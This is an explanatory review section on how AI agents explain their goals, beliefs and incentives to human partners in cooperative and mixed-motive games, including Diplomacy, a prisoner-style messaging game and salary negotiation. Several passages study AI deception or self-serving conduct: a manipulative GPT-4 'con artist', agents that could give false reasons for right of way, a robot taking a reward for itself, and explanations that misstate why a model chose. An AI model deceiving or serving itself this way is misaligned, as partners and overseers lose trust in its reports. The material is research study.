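To make the AI's moves easier to interpret, Yu and colleagues needed a model of how people interpret them. They assumed that an observer updates a belief about each possible goal g by Bayes' rule:

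belief in g ∝ prior belief in g × P(first move | g) × P(second move | g) × …

Here P(move | g) is the probability that a player heading for g would make that move. In an invented example, the belief in each shape starts at 1/2, and a step upward has a probability of 0.6 for a player heading for the star and 0.3 for one heading for the triangle. The belief in the star is then 2/3 after one step upward and 4/5 after two. The fetcher's rule works the same way, except that a move away from a station always counts as 20 times less likely if that station is the goal.

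The researchers then gave the AI a bonus in training for moves that pointed an observer to its true goal. People guessed the goals of these AIs correctly significantly more often. They did best when the AI's model of the observer used probabilities learned from real players rather than shortest paths.

In the third experiment, Yu and colleagues assigned each of 400 people to play 30 games with one of five AIs, with a bonus of 5 cents whenever both players reached the same shape. One AI had trained with a simulated human who guesses the AI's goal and acts on the guess. Another had trained with a simulated human who ignores what the AI is doing. The other three learned without any data from people, by playing with either copies of themselves or a varied set of artificial partners. The AI whose simulated partner guessed its goal produced significantly better joint performance than any of the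 others (p < 0.0001 against the AI whose simulated partner ignored it). Another experiment with 300 people in a simpler grid gave the same result.

In one layout, this AI began by moving up, towards the star, and 10 of its 12 human partners also went to the star. An AI trained only with copies of itself moved down without making its goal clear, and 5 of its 13 partners ended up at the same shape as the AI. Yu and colleagues chose this layout to illustrate the difference. In another layout, most of the AIs waited for the human to show a preference first, and accounting for beliefs brought no advantage.

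The benefit depends on an attentive partner. In simulations with a partner who guessed the AI's goal, the AI that allowed for beliefs scored 0.77, compared with 0.66 for the AI that had trained with an inattentive partner. With a partner who ignored the AI, the first scored 0.58 and the second 0.63. The real participants were evidently attentive enough for signaling to help.

The AI in this game communicates through its route, so participants have nothing extra to read, unlike Overcooked players who saw arrows predicting an AI's next moves. But the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from clearer signals, because an AI that expects its partner to adapt can also plan better. For example, it can go to the nearer shape and leave its partner to follow.

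### How to describe a reward function to a person

In the games so far, a goal is a place on the map. Many goals are instead a balance between several things, such as speed and safety, and a person who wants to understand such a goal has to understand a reward function. Sanneman and Shah (2021), in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, consider the simplest kind, a weighted sum

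R = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …

where each feature f is something the AI's score depends on and each weight w gives the points it is worth. They distinguish six ways of describing such a function. The examples below are invented, for an AI in the damaged building that gets 8 points per crate and 2 per person and loses 1 per step.

| Description | Example |
|---|---|
| All features and weights | "8 points per crate, 2 per person, minus 1 per step" |
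| The most important features | "I get 8 points for each crate" |
| A broader concept | "Supplies count for more than rescues" |
| A demonstration | A replay of the AI walking past a person to reach a crate |
| A summary of behavior | Clips of the moments when a wrong move would cost the AI most |
| A breakdown of one decision | "Left: 8 for the crate, minus 3 for steps. Right: 2 for the person, minus 1 for steps" |

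The first three describe what counts toward the AI's goal, and the last three show how the AI acts on it. The full list of weights is exact, but a participant still has to work out which way the AI will turn. A replay shows which way it turned but doesn't determine the weights, because an AI that puts zero weight on people would walk past them too. Sanneman and Shah expected direct descriptions to work better in simple domains and demonstrations to work better in complex ones.

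They also propose four tests of whether a person has understood. The person describes in their own words how the AI decides, or picks its features from a list and weights them. They can also choose which of several routes the AI would prefer, or carry out the best route themselves. The last test compares rewards:

score = 1 − (reward of the best route − reward of the person's route) / reward of the best route

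If the best route earns 20 points and the person finds one that earns 15, the score is 0.75. None of the four tests measures joint performance, and the 2021 paper describes a planned experiment and reports no results. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review, reports that Sanneman and Shah later used a statistical analysis to separate two aspects of alignment between people's goals and an agent's reward. They called these feature alignment, which is roughly agreement on what matters, and policy alignment, which is roughly agreement on what to do, and two parties can have the first without the second.

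*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) reports a test of the last kind of description, a breakdown of individual decisions. The test involved 124 people and an AI that plays a simple strategy game. One display used bars to show how much of each type of reward the AI expected from each option. Another, a saliency map, highlighted the parts of the screen that most affected its choice. Only the group with both displays understood the AI significantly better than the group with neither. The study did not measure how people played with the AI.

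### Robot scouts that learn their commander's values

A robot can also describe its estimate of the human's reward function so that the human can correct it. *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2022) describes a game based on this idea. A participant commands three robot scouts, which have to find a safe path across an unknown map of 20 by 20 tiles. On the way they can save time, investigate suspicious devices, explore more of the map or collect resources. The participant sees how much each of these four aims matters on the mission, as a percentage. The scouts initially assume 25 percent for each and have to infer the real values. They have no interests of their own, so the goal is shared, but at first only the human knows it.

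In each round, every scout proposes a route and the participant accepts or rejects it. The scouts treat an acceptance as more likely if the route suits the participant's values:

P(accept) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(V₁ − V₀)))

V₁ is the value of the team's plans with the route and V₀ their value without it, both calculated with the participant's weights, and β is how consistently the participant follows those weights. In another invented example, a route saves 3 units of time but gives up 2 units of resources, and β is 1. A participant who gives time a weight of 0.7 and resources 0.1 gains 3 × 0.7 − 2 × 0.1 = 1.9, and accepts with a probability of 0.87. If the two weights are swapped, the route loses 1.1 and the probability falls to 0.25. An acceptance is therefore evidence that time matters to the participant, and the scouts update their estimate. They also adjust for a helpful commander's tendency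 to choose the combination of replies that teaches them most.

Yuan and colleagues compared three groups of 45 people. The scouts behaved by the same rules in all three.

- One group saw only the proposed routes.
- Another also saw a brief explanation of each route's main benefit, for example that it was among the fastest the scouts had considered.
- The third also saw a full explanation, which added what the route would cost and how the scouts' estimate of the commander's values was changing.

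The researchers measured understanding in both directions with Kendall's τ, which compares two rankings. Four aims form six pairs, and τ is the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings, around 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones.

Agreement between the scouts' estimate and the commander's true values was about 0.2 without explanations, 0.4 with brief ones and 0.5 with full ones. If there are no ties, the scouts ordered about 60, 70 and 75 percent of the pairs correctly. The group without explanations fell behind the other two within the first quarter of the game. The difference between brief and full explanations was not significant.

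During the game, participants also used sliders to estimate the scouts' current values. Without explanations, their estimates did not improve over the game (p = 0.776), so they learned little about the scouts' beliefs from watching the proposals. Accuracy leveled off halfway through the game for participants given full explanations, and three quarters of the way through for those given brief ones. From the halfway point on, participants given full explanations were significantly more accurate than those given brief ones.

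The published results exclude 13 of the 148 people who passed the attention checks, because their alignment figures were outliers. Removing people based on the outcome being studied makes each group look more uniform and can make p-values too small. The finding that scouts learned faster with explanations is probably still reliable, because its p-values were below 0.001 throughout the game. The advantage of full over brief explanations in participants' estimates is less certain, with p-values between 0.019 and 0.031.

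Games with full explanations also took longer, averaging 32.3 minutes, compared with 22.5 with brief explanations and 20.8 with none, although the number of rounds was about the same. Trust did not differ significantly between the groups, perhaps because the scouts always reached their destination. The study shows better understanding during play, but Yuan and colleagues left the effect on task performance to future work.

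Only the full explanations described the scouts' changing beliefs, so comparing them with the brief ones matters most here. Those descriptions helped people know what the scouts believed but did not significantly help the scouts learn. A sentence about what each route was good for seems to have been enough to improve people's replies.

### When does knowing a belief lead to a better move?

In theory, people should teach a robot better if they know what it believes, because they can then correct its mistakes and skip what it already knows. Sanneman and Shah point out that this requires keeping track of the robot's beliefs throughout the interaction, which may be too hard for people without the robot's help. In *Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) build a mathematical model of a human who chooses actions according to an estimate of the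 robot's belief and updates that estimate after watching what the robot does. In their analysis, the robot can learn the right values only if the human keeps taking actions that would be less likely under any other values, so knowing the robot's mistake doesn't help a person who has no such action available.

In decision theory, the value of such knowledge is the expected result when the player can choose a different move for each belief, minus the expected result of the best single move chosen without knowing the belief. In the worker-fetcher game, suppose the worker can take a direct route or a clearer one, with the following invented numbers of steps until the fetcher arrives.

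| The fetcher's belief | Direct route | Clearer route |
|---|---|---|
| Leans towards the right station | 10 | 11 |
| Leans towards a wrong station | 15 | 12 |

If both beliefs are equally likely and the worker can't see which one the fetcher has, the clearer route is better, averaging 11.5 steps compared with 12.5 for the direct route. A worker who can see the belief takes the direct route in the first case and the clearer one in the second, which averages 11 steps, so the display saves half a step on average.

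Seeing the fetcher's belief saves no steps if the clearer route is as short as the direct one, because the worker should then take the clearer route whatever the fetcher believes. The two routes are often equally short on a grid. If nothing is in the way, going left and then up takes as many steps as going up and then left, so a worker can choose the order that rules out more stations without walking further. Participants who noticed this didn't need to see the fetcher's belief, which may be another reason the display did not improve their scores.

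In the star-and-triangle game, by contrast, the best move depends entirely on where the AI is going, and people could barely tell this from its ordinary moves. Yuan's commanders fall between the two cases. They could accept or reject each of three routes, so they had only eight possible replies per round. If investigating devices matters and all three routes avoid devices, the commander should usually reject all three, whether the scouts give devices a weight of 5 percent or 15. Yuan and colleagues suggest this as one reason the full explanations did not improve the scouts' learning. They also suggest that participants may have had no attention left for the extra detail.

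People have many more options when they teach a robot by demonstration, and here the robot's stated belief did change what they demonstrated. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a person who shows a robot arm how to carry a cup of coffee across a table. The person always keeps the cup upright but passes a laptop at varying distances. The robot can't tell whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or was just concentrating on the cup. The paper's program looks for features that vary unusually widely across the demonstrations. The robot then names them, for example by saying it is uncertain about the distance to the laptop, and asks for new demonstrations that take them into account.

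In a user study with a real robot arm, people gave more informative demonstrations after such a message than after no guidance or after watching the robot's behavior. The robot's only aim was to learn the person's preferences, so the two shared a goal. The study measured how well people taught the robot, not how well they performed a task together. The message was useful because it pointed out a gap that the person might not have noticed and could fill by moving the arm differently.

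Telling people about beliefs also takes time and attention. *Gap the (Theory of) Mind* cites an experiment in which people felt interrupted when a robot asked about their intentions, although their measured performance did not suffer. *From Assumptions to Actions* (2026) reports a study in which 12 people worked with three versions of an AI toward a shared goal in a simulated household. One version sent a message before every physical action, one never sent any, and one sent a message only when its program calculated that this was worthwhile. In interviews, participants said that constant messages disrupted their work, while silence made the AI's intentions unclear and the AI harder to trust. These findings are only suggestive because the study was so small.

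All these benefits also depend on the players wanting each other's beliefs to be correct. *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming* (2023) studies robots that do or do not adopt a person's preferences. The human and the robot each have their own reward function, and neither is the true one. If the worker in Amitai's game scored extra points for reaching the station alone, the same display would show when the fetcher was wrong about the worker's goal, and the worker would have a reason not to correct the mistake.

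## What can an AI explain when the players' interests partly conflict?

When interests partly conflict, a player needs to know not only what the others believe but also who gains from a move, how the others will probably respond, and which of them are likely to help. *Explaining Decisions of Agents in Mixed-Motive Games* (Orner, Maksimov and colleagues, 2025) develops a type of explanation for each of these last three questions and tests all three types in mixed-motive games with three or more players.

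Each explanation takes one player's viewpoint, and participants in the user studies saw the game from that same viewpoint. The person and the AI being explained therefore want the same player to do well, and their conflict is with the other players. An AI teammate with its own reward would raise a further problem, because it might not describe its interests honestly.

### Two games with changing alliances

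In Diplomacy, seven players each control a European great power in the years before the First World War. They write orders for their armies and fleets in secret, and all the orders take effect at once. Units can support the attack or defense of other units, including those of other players. A player wins by holding at least 18 of the standard map's 34 supply centers (Orner and colleagues give the total as 36). Players need allies to get far, but only one can win, so alliances form and break up during the game.

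Orner and colleagues used no-press Diplomacy, in which players can't send messages and have to infer each other's intentions from their moves. Players can also use moves to signal their intentions. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that Diplodocus, an agent Meta AI introduced for this version of the game in 2022, made moves that had no tactical purpose but signaled cooperation.

According to *Cooperate to Compete* (2026), Diplomacy is so complex that planning skill matters more than how the players coordinate, which is a drawback for a testbed. Orner and colleagues therefore also designed a much simpler game, Communicate Out of Prison, in which three players try to avoid punishment for a robbery. In each of four rounds, every player sends a private message to one of the others. Then all three announce at the same time whether they consider each of the others guilty or innocent.

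If all three players call each other innocent, each gets 5 years in prison. If they all blame each other, each gets 20. But if two players call each other innocent and both blame the third, those two go free and the third gets 20 years. Whatever the others announce, a player never does worse by blaming both of them, so a player who ignores the conversation should always blame both. The messages don't directly affect the sentences, but they can change what the others announce.

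GPT-4 played all three roles: a manipulative con artist, a trusting and honest "simple person", and a selfish but fairly honest politician who prefers simple people. In 40 games, the con artist blamed both of the others 31 times. It received 660 years in total, compared with 140 for the politician and 120 for the simple person, because the other two usually teamed up against it. Blaming everyone is the best choice only once the others' announcements are fixed, but the con artist's messages had already helped turn the other two players against it.

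### What an action is expected to bring each player

The most basic explanation gives the expected utility of an action for every player, where utility is a number for how good a result is for that player. The program calculates it in four steps:

1. It fixes the action it wants to explain, such as an Austrian attack on Venice.
2. It draws an action for each of the other players from that player's policy and plays out the turn.
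3. It works out each player's utility, R + γV(s′), where R is the reward from that turn and V(s′) is an estimate of how well the player can expect to do from the new situation s′.
4. It repeats the simulation many times and averages each player's results.

Orner and colleagues tried this on two messages they had written for the politician to send to the simple person, one friendly and one very hostile. The table shows the expected years in prison.

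| Message | Con artist | Simple person | Politician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly | 17 | 2 | 5 |
| Hostile | 0 | 18 | 14 |

The politician's own figures are enough to show that it does better with the friendly message. The other columns show who benefits from each message, and so who might welcome or resent it.

Values in Diplomacy are harder to understand than years in prison, so the program expresses each one in standard deviations above or below the player's average in simulations with no fixed action. On one board in the user study, a strategy that included an attack on Venice had a value of −0.30 for Italy.

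The paper also describes a way to answer questions such as "Why not keep the army in Paris?" Changing one order is often not enough, because other units may depend on it. The program instead draws complete sets of orders from the policy, keeps those that meet the player's request, and picks the one with the best weighted sum of expected utility and similarity to the original plan.

### How the others will probably reply

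A second explanation shows what the other players are likely to do. The program again fixes the action and simulates the turn many times, but records the action each of the other players takes most often. In Diplomacy, these actions appear as arrows on the map.

The arrows show one possible outcome, which may be rare even if every arrow is the best guess for its player. If each of the six other powers makes its most common set of moves in 40 percent of simulations, independently of the rest, all six do so together in only 0.4⁶, or about 0.4 percent, of simulations.

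Language-model players rarely write the same message twice, so the program can't simply count messages. As an explanation, Orner and colleagues instead showed how the game ended when GPT-4 picked the most probable next piece of text at every step. In one case, the con artist went free and the other two got 20 years each. When GPT-4 chose its words with some randomness, as it normally did in their simulations, the game never ended that way. They therefore left this explanation out of their user study of Communicate Out of Prison.

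### Which players gain and lose together

The third explanation estimates which players' interests agree in the current situation. The program simulates the game without fixing anyone's action and records every player's utility each time. For each pair of players, it then calculates the correlation

r = Σ(a − ā)(b − b̄) / √(Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(b − b̄)²)

Here a and b are the two players' utilities in one simulation, and ā and b̄ are their averages. The result lies between −1 and 1. An invented example with three players and five simulations shows how it works.

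| Simulation | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 |

Each player's values average 3. A's differences from that average are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and B's are −1, −2, 1, 0 and 2. Multiplying them pair by pair and adding the products gives 2 + 2 + 0 + 0 + 4 = 8. Each player's squared differences add up to 10, so the correlation between A and B is 8/10 = 0.8. The same calculation gives −0.8 for A and C and −1 for B and C.

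A and B therefore tend to do well in the same simulations, while C tends to do well when A does badly. B's and C's utilities always add up to 6, so every point B gains is a point C loses. If A needs an ally, these figures suggest B.

The correlation doesn't measure how much is at stake. If all of C's utilities were ten times as large, its correlations with A and B would stay the same. A positive value also doesn't prove that two players help each other, since both may benefit when a third player is weak. Orner and colleagues interpret the correlation as friendliness only if one player's actions can affect the other's result.

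A correlation of zero also does not always separate friends from enemies. If p players divide a fixed total and their results vary equally, the correlations between their results must average −1/(p − 1). With seven players, that is about −0.17, so a pair with a correlation of zero is more closely aligned than the average pair. In such a game, comparing a player's correlations with each other is safer than interpreting each one alone.

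Five simulations would also be far too few in practice. With five, the 95 percent confidence interval for a correlation of 0.8 would run from about −0.3 to 0.99, so A and B might not be allies. With 200, it would run from about 0.74 to 0.84. Orner and colleagues repeated their estimates for Diplomacy with samples of up to about 200 simulations and found that the results stabilized at a manageable sample size, though this size depends on the game and the position.

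### How the numbers depend on the assumed policies

More simulations make the estimates more precise, but they don't help if the simulated players behave differently from the real ones. All three explanations depend on the policies the program assumes, and a small change in those policies can reverse the recommendation in the first. In Rescue or Collect, suppose the AI calculates the expected points for each of its two actions, first assuming that the human rescues 75 percent of the time and then assuming 90 percent. Each cell gives the human's points, then the AI's.

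| AI's action | Human rescues 75% of the time | Human rescues 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Rescue | 8, 3 | 9.2, 3.6 |
| Collect | 0.75, 4.25 | 0.3, 3.5 |

The AI earns more by collecting at 75 percent and slightly more by rescuing at 90 percent, so an explanation of its choice would be incomplete without the assumption about the human.

The correlation can change even more. Suppose chance decides who speaks before each game, the speaker announces the outcome it prefers, and the other player goes along with it. Half the games then end with both rescuing (10 points for the human and 4 for the AI) and half with both collecting (3 and 8). The human does best when the AI does worst, so the correlation is −1. Now suppose nobody speaks, the human always rescues, and the AI rescues half the time. The human then gets 10 points and the AI 4, or the human gets 0 and the AI 3, so the correlation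 is 1.

The pair with a correlation of −1 is the better team, with an average joint score (the sum of both players' points) of 12.5, compared with 8.5 for the other pair. The correlation measures how the players' results vary together across the simulated games, not how much they gain by cooperating. A participant who saw −1 labeled as low friendliness might wrongly conclude that working with this partner was pointless.

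In Communicate Out of Prison, alliances also depended on the players' personalities. With the original three personalities, the correlations showed the politician and the simple person allied against the con artist. When the researchers replaced the con artist with a second politician but kept the same rules and payoffs, the correlations no longer showed a lasting alliance. In 20 of the 40 games, the simple person blamed only one politician, and in 17, only the other.

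For Diplomacy, the policies came from a neural network trained on the game. To check whether the correlations made sense to people, Orner and colleagues asked a strong player and an intermediate one to name the friendliest and most hostile powers on 30 boards. They then scored how well these choices matched a ranking by correlation, with 1 as a perfect match. The scores ranged from 0.66 to 0.81, compared with 0.55 to 0.58 for random rankings. The two players agreed with each other about as well, with scores from 0.72 to 0.86.

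This check assumes that the simulated players behave much like people, but a strong AI opponent may not. Diplodocus repeatedly found strategies that experienced players would usually avoid, and it often gave up areas they would consider vital to defend. Simulations based on human habits could therefore be wrong about its next move, and so about who stands to gain.

### A consequence is not always a reason

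These explanations describe an action's likely results, which may not be the reason the program chose it. In a further test, Orner and colleagues asked GPT-4, playing each of the three personalities, which of two messages it would rather send. Without an explanation, it picked the message listed first in 291 of 300 trials, so its choice evidently depended on the order of the messages, not on the expected years in prison. When the researchers added the expected years and the correlations to its instructions, it picked the message with the better expected result in 275 of 300 trials.

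"This message should keep me out of prison" might therefore have been an accurate prediction but a false account of why GPT-4 chose the message. A player can still use the prediction to decide what to do, but predicting the agent's next choice requires knowing how it actually chooses. But GPT-4 always preferred a friendly message to an extremely hostile one, so the order probably mattered most when it had no strong preference.

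### Diplomacy players judge two strategies

Orner and colleagues recruited 26 people who knew the rules of Diplomacy and excluded three who gave inconsistent answers or failed a knowledge test, leaving 23 for analysis. The participants looked at three boards from the viewpoint of one power and judged two strategies on each, without playing with the agent. One of the two strategies had a higher expected utility.

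Participants rated from 1 to 5 how willing they were to choose each strategy and how well they understood its effects on allies and enemies. They then saw an explanation and rated both again. Everyone saw each of three types of explanation once: the others' probable moves, the expected utilities with the correlations, and all of these together. The table shows how many participants changed their ratings in the direction the researchers expected, with the number who changed them in the opposite direction in brackets.

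| Explanation | More willing to choose the better strategy | Less willing to choose the worse strategy | Higher rating of own understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probable moves | 57% (17%) | 52% (13%) | 23% (5%) |
| Expected utilities and correlations | 65% (9%) | 43% (0%) | 36% (5%) |
| All of these | 65% (0%) | 57% (13%) | 41% (5%) |

All the changes were significant except the rise in understanding with probable moves alone (p = 0.102). The differences between the explanations are much less certain. Only 22 people rated their understanding, so the three percentages in the last column represent about 5, 8 and 9 people. None of these three results would remain significant after a strict correction for the nine tests in the table.

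Participants also rated the combined explanation highest on six of seven qualities (all except simplicity), but the sample was too small to establish a difference on any single quality.

The study shows that the explanations changed people's minds, but not that they improved people's judgment. It counted a strategy as better if it had a higher expected utility, and the explanation usually displayed that utility, so someone who simply followed the display would seem to have understood the position. The researchers could have tested this by giving some participants misleading figures, much as Wang and colleagues showed some Overcooked players random arrows. The study also had no group that answered twice without an explanation, so some people may have changed their ratings just because they had longer to think about the board.

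### Students judge two messages

The second user study used Communicate Out of Prison. Orner and colleagues recruited 38 graduate students in computer science and excluded 5 who said they didn't understand the explanations, leaving 33. The participants read one to three conversations from simulated games, again without playing themselves, and judged two messages that one of the players might send next.

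The explanation listed the average years in prison each player could expect after each message, along with the correlations, labeled as a friendliness analysis. On one screen, player A's friendliness was −0.484 with B and 0.484 with C. Equal and opposite values like these arise when B's and C's results are exactly opposed, as in the example with five simulations.

After seeing the explanation, participants moved towards the message with the better expected result in 73 percent of cases and away from it in 5 percent. Their opinion of which player was more trustworthy shifted as expected in 59 percent of cases and the other way in 9 percent. They raised their rating of how well they understood the messages' influence in 30 percent of cases and lowered it in about 8 percent.

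The published p-values, as low as 3 × 10⁻⁹, overstate the evidence. If 33 people had each given one answer and 78 percent had changed it, the p-value could not be this small even if all the changes went in the same direction. The analysis therefore seems to count every conversation separately, although answers from the same person are not independent. The shift in message choice is still large enough to be convincing. But excluding people who didn't understand the explanations makes the explanations look more effective than they would be for everyone. This study also lacked a group that received misleading explanations.

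Measuring performance would require people to play the game, as they did in a study of AI advice. *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy* (Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues, 2024) reports twelve games with 41 people, using the version of Diplomacy in which players exchange messages. An advisor based on Cicero, Meta AI's agent for this version, suggested moves, messages, both or neither, with the type of advice chosen at random each turn. Players competed for individual scores, and the advisor did not explain its suggestions.

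Players tended to gain slightly more supply centers with both move and message advice, and slightly fewer with none. Message advice alone was associated with worse results. Newcomers accepted about a third of the suggested moves, while experienced players accepted 6 percent. Gu and colleagues found that the advisor sometimes suggested attacking a power the player wanted as an ally. They suspect that the advice reflected how Cicero itself would have played, and that players willing to give up some advantage for mutual gain found it less useful. An AI meant to help a player can therefore still give advice that conflicts with the player's goals.

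### Who gives way when paths cross

Raymond, Gunes and Prorok (2019), in *Culture-Based Explainable Human-Agent Deconfliction*, tested explanations in a game with human participants. In Busy Barracks, a participant and eight AI agents move across a grid, each towards its own destination. Two players' interests conflict when their paths cross, because each would rather keep going while the other detours, but both want to avoid a collision.

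The participant starts with 50 units of fuel and loses 1 for every move or wait, 5 for every collision and 1 for every 10 seconds of playing time. The participant's individual score is the fuel left at the end. It doesn't account for detours the agents make, and the study did not measure a joint score.

Written rules determine who has the right of way. In the simplest version, a player with a task goes ahead of one without, and otherwise the player with the higher rank goes first. The agents always follow the rules. The participant can see an agent's path and properties, but has to work out which rule applies. A mistake by the participant makes the two either collide or both take a detour.

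To settle a dispute, the program has the two players take turns giving reasons in the background. Suppose agent 1 has rank 2 and a task, and agent 2 has rank 4 and no task. Agent 2 can claim priority because of its rank, agent 1 can answer that it has a task, and agent 2 then has no reply. An explanation gives the participant a short hint with the winning reason and one that lost, for example "You have the higher rank, but the other player has a task" (invented wording).

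Participants could work out everything in the hint from the screen and the rules. Raymond and colleagues tested whether doing this reasoning for people helps more when there are more rules. They assigned 35 students and staff to a version with two rules (11 people), four rules (12) or nine (12). The map and the agents' behavior were the same in all three. Everyone played one round with hints and one without, in alternating order, and had the printed rules in both.

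Hints improved scores most in the version with nine rules, measured by each person's change in score from the round without hints to the round with them. The published test statistics also show how often a player with more rules benefited more than a player with fewer, across all possible pairs from the two groups.

| Groups compared | Pairs in which the player with more rules benefited more | p |
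|---|---|---|
| Nine rules and two | 91% | 0.0004 |
| Nine rules and four | 76% | 0.015 |
| Four rules and two | 63% | 0.147 |

Collisions followed the same pattern, improving significantly more under nine rules than under four or two. Hints also made the game feel less challenging, again mostly under nine rules. The effect on time was less clear. The three groups didn't differ significantly overall (p = 0.16), but the nine-rule group did better than the two-rule group in a direct comparison (p = 0.04).

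With nine rules, players scored higher with hints than without (p = 0.019). With two rules, they scored lower with hints (p = 0.03). The evidence that hints do harm is weak, because the test was one-sided, and a two-sided test would give p ≈ 0.06. The test also treated the two rounds as if different people had played them. Reading time can't explain much of the drop, since 10 seconds used only one unit of fuel.

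The groups were small, so the true differences may be smaller than the measured ones. The design still supports the link with complexity better than a comparison of separate studies could, because only the rules and the properties they refer to changed. The players' comments are also consistent with this link. Six of the 11 people with two rules said the hints weren't useful, 5 of the 12 with four rules used the hints to check their own reasoning, and 9 of the 12 with nine rules relied mainly on the hints.

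That reliance was safe in Busy Barracks because the agents couldn't lie about their rank or tasks and always acted on the result of the dispute. It would be riskier with an agent that could give a false reason to gain the right of way, since the people who most need the hint are the least able to check it.

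## Do explanations help when the AI teammate pursues its own objective?

To test this directly, a researcher would pair people with an AI that scores points for a different goal, explain the AI to only some of them, and compare how well the people and the AI do with and without explanations. Such experiments seem to be rare. In the studies that Hughes and Habli reviewed, the most common setup was one human and one AI trying to win a game together. Researchers may have run such a test under another name, but the closest known experiment used text conversations rather than a game on a map. Some participants could read part of the AI's reasoning while they negotiated with it or asked it for information.

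### Games with part of the design

The search game in *Evaluation of Performance-Trust vs Moral-Trust Violation in 3D Environment* (2022) has divergent goals and could easily include explanations. A human and a robot search for objects in either a flat grid or a 3D search-and-rescue setting. Each object they collect changes a team score, an individual score or both.

| Object | Team score | Individual score |
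|---|---|---|
| Fire extinguisher | +100 | 0 |
| Fire | −100 | 0 |
| Life potion | −100 | +100 |

The participant then decides whether to include or discard the robot's score before seeing it. The game therefore measures trust through participants' choices as well as their self-reports.

A fire and a potion each reduce the team's score by 100 points, so the score alone isn't enough to tell whether the robot made a mistake or served itself. The paper links mistakes to poor performance and self-serving choices to a lack of moral integrity. An explanation could distinguish them by attributing the loss to a perception error ("I mistook the fire for an extinguisher") or to a different goal ("I took the potion for my own score").

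The honest explanation could also lower the team's score. Suppose the robot collects three extinguishers and one potion, which would add 200 points to the team score. A participant who discards the robot's score after hearing about the potion gives up those points. This is a calculation, not a finding, because the paper compares kinds of trust violation rather than explanations.

Other games each have part of the design. In the cooking game of *NestRL* (2026), the instructions warn participants that the AI may prefer a different recipe. A 40-second episode succeeds only if the team delivers a recipe containing the ingredient the participant picked up, and participants earn a bonus of 62.5 cents for each round of five successful deliveries. The human and the AI succeed or fail together, so they share a goal even though their strategies clash. In the trivia game of *Learning to Lie* (2025),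 by contrast, the AI works against a human team that has to decide how much influence to give it.

### Negotiating with an AI that shows its reasoning

*Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions* (Cohen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studied conversations in which the human and the AI had partly conflicting goals. The researchers randomly assigned each of 290 people in the United States to one of five scenarios. Participants received a private goal and then exchanged up to 20 turns of text with an AI built on a language model.

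In two of the scenarios, the participant played a job candidate and the AI a hiring manager. They negotiated over a salary between 100,000 and 120,000 dollars and a starting date between June 1 and August 1, with five options for each. Neither was supposed to tell the other how many points an option was worth.

Each extra $5,000 of salary gave the candidate 1,500 points and lowered the manager's score by the same amount. Each delay of about two weeks in the start date gave the manager 600 points. In the high-stakes version, the candidate lost 600 points for each delay, so every deal was worth 8,400 points in total and the two could only compete over the split. In the low-stakes version, the candidate lost only 200 points for each delay, so the total rose from 6,800 points for a June 1 start to 8,400 for an August 1 start.

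Suppose the two are about to agree on 110,000 dollars and June 1. Moving to 115,000 dollars and August 1 would give the manager 900 more points in either version. The candidate would gain 700 points in the low-stakes version but lose 900 in the high-stakes version. An explanation of what the AI wants can help both sides in the low-stakes version, because the candidate learns that a late start is worth offering in return for more pay. In the high-stakes version, it can help one side only at the other's expense, unless it prevents the talks from failing.

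The labels are a little misleading because the two versions differ in how much the starting date matters to the candidate and in whether a trade can benefit both sides. Either could explain a difference in results.

The researchers varied the AI's transparency by either hiding its "thinking tokens", the text in which it reasons before replying, or occasionally showing them to the participant. These could reveal the AI's reasons and interests, but what a participant learned depended on what the model wrote. The researchers also set the AI's warmth, expertise, adaptability and ability to infer the other person's beliefs to high or low. They compared a baseline AI that was high in all five traits with versions that each had one trait set to low.

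### Better communication, lower trust

A second language model scored the transcripts, and participants answered a questionnaire. In both hiring versions, the model rated communication as more transparent and adaptable when the AI showed its reasoning. Participants who saw the reasoning thought that they had achieved less of their own goal and that the AI was less truthful. Despite this distrust, they made about as many deals as participants who could not see the reasoning.

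Transparency lowered points in the high-stakes negotiation and raised them in the low-stakes one. Every high-stakes deal is worth 8,400 points and the number of deals did not fall, so if the scoring was accurate, transparency can't have reduced the joint score (the sum of both players' points), and one side must have gained what the other lost. Cohen and colleagues do not specify whose points they report, but they seem to mean the candidate's, because they describe agreeable simulated candidates, who earned fewer points, as poorer negotiators. If so, the AI gained points in the high-stakes negotiation when its reasoning was shown.

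It isn't obvious why reading an opponent's reasoning would make a person bargain worse. The AI may have written down a limit, such as "I should not go above 105,000 dollars", that the candidate took as fixed. Or the AI may have reasoned better when the system displayed its thoughts. The results don't distinguish between these possibilities.

Cohen and colleagues interpret the higher points in the low-stakes version as a sign that transparency can help people find trades that benefit both sides. This fits the payoffs, but the candidate's points alone can't confirm it, because a candidate who gets 5,000 dollars more gains 1,500 points even if the manager loses the same number. Checking it would also require the manager's points, or just the starting dates, since the joint score in this version depends only on the date.

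In the low-stakes version, participants seem to have earned more but felt less successful, perhaps partly because the AI's reasoning showed them what else they could have had. For example, a candidate who settles for $110,000 may be disappointed to learn that the AI would have gone to $115,000.

The instructions printed in the paper's appendix do not quite match this scheme. They give the AI 6,000 points for a June 15 start in the low-stakes version, and the candidate 6,000 points for a July 15 start in the high-stakes version. The payoff table has 600 in both cases. The larger figures may be misprints, since the same instructions put each player's maximum at 8,400 points. If the players did see them, the high-stakes version was not a pure contest and the comparison between the versions means little.

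### When the AI has something to withhold

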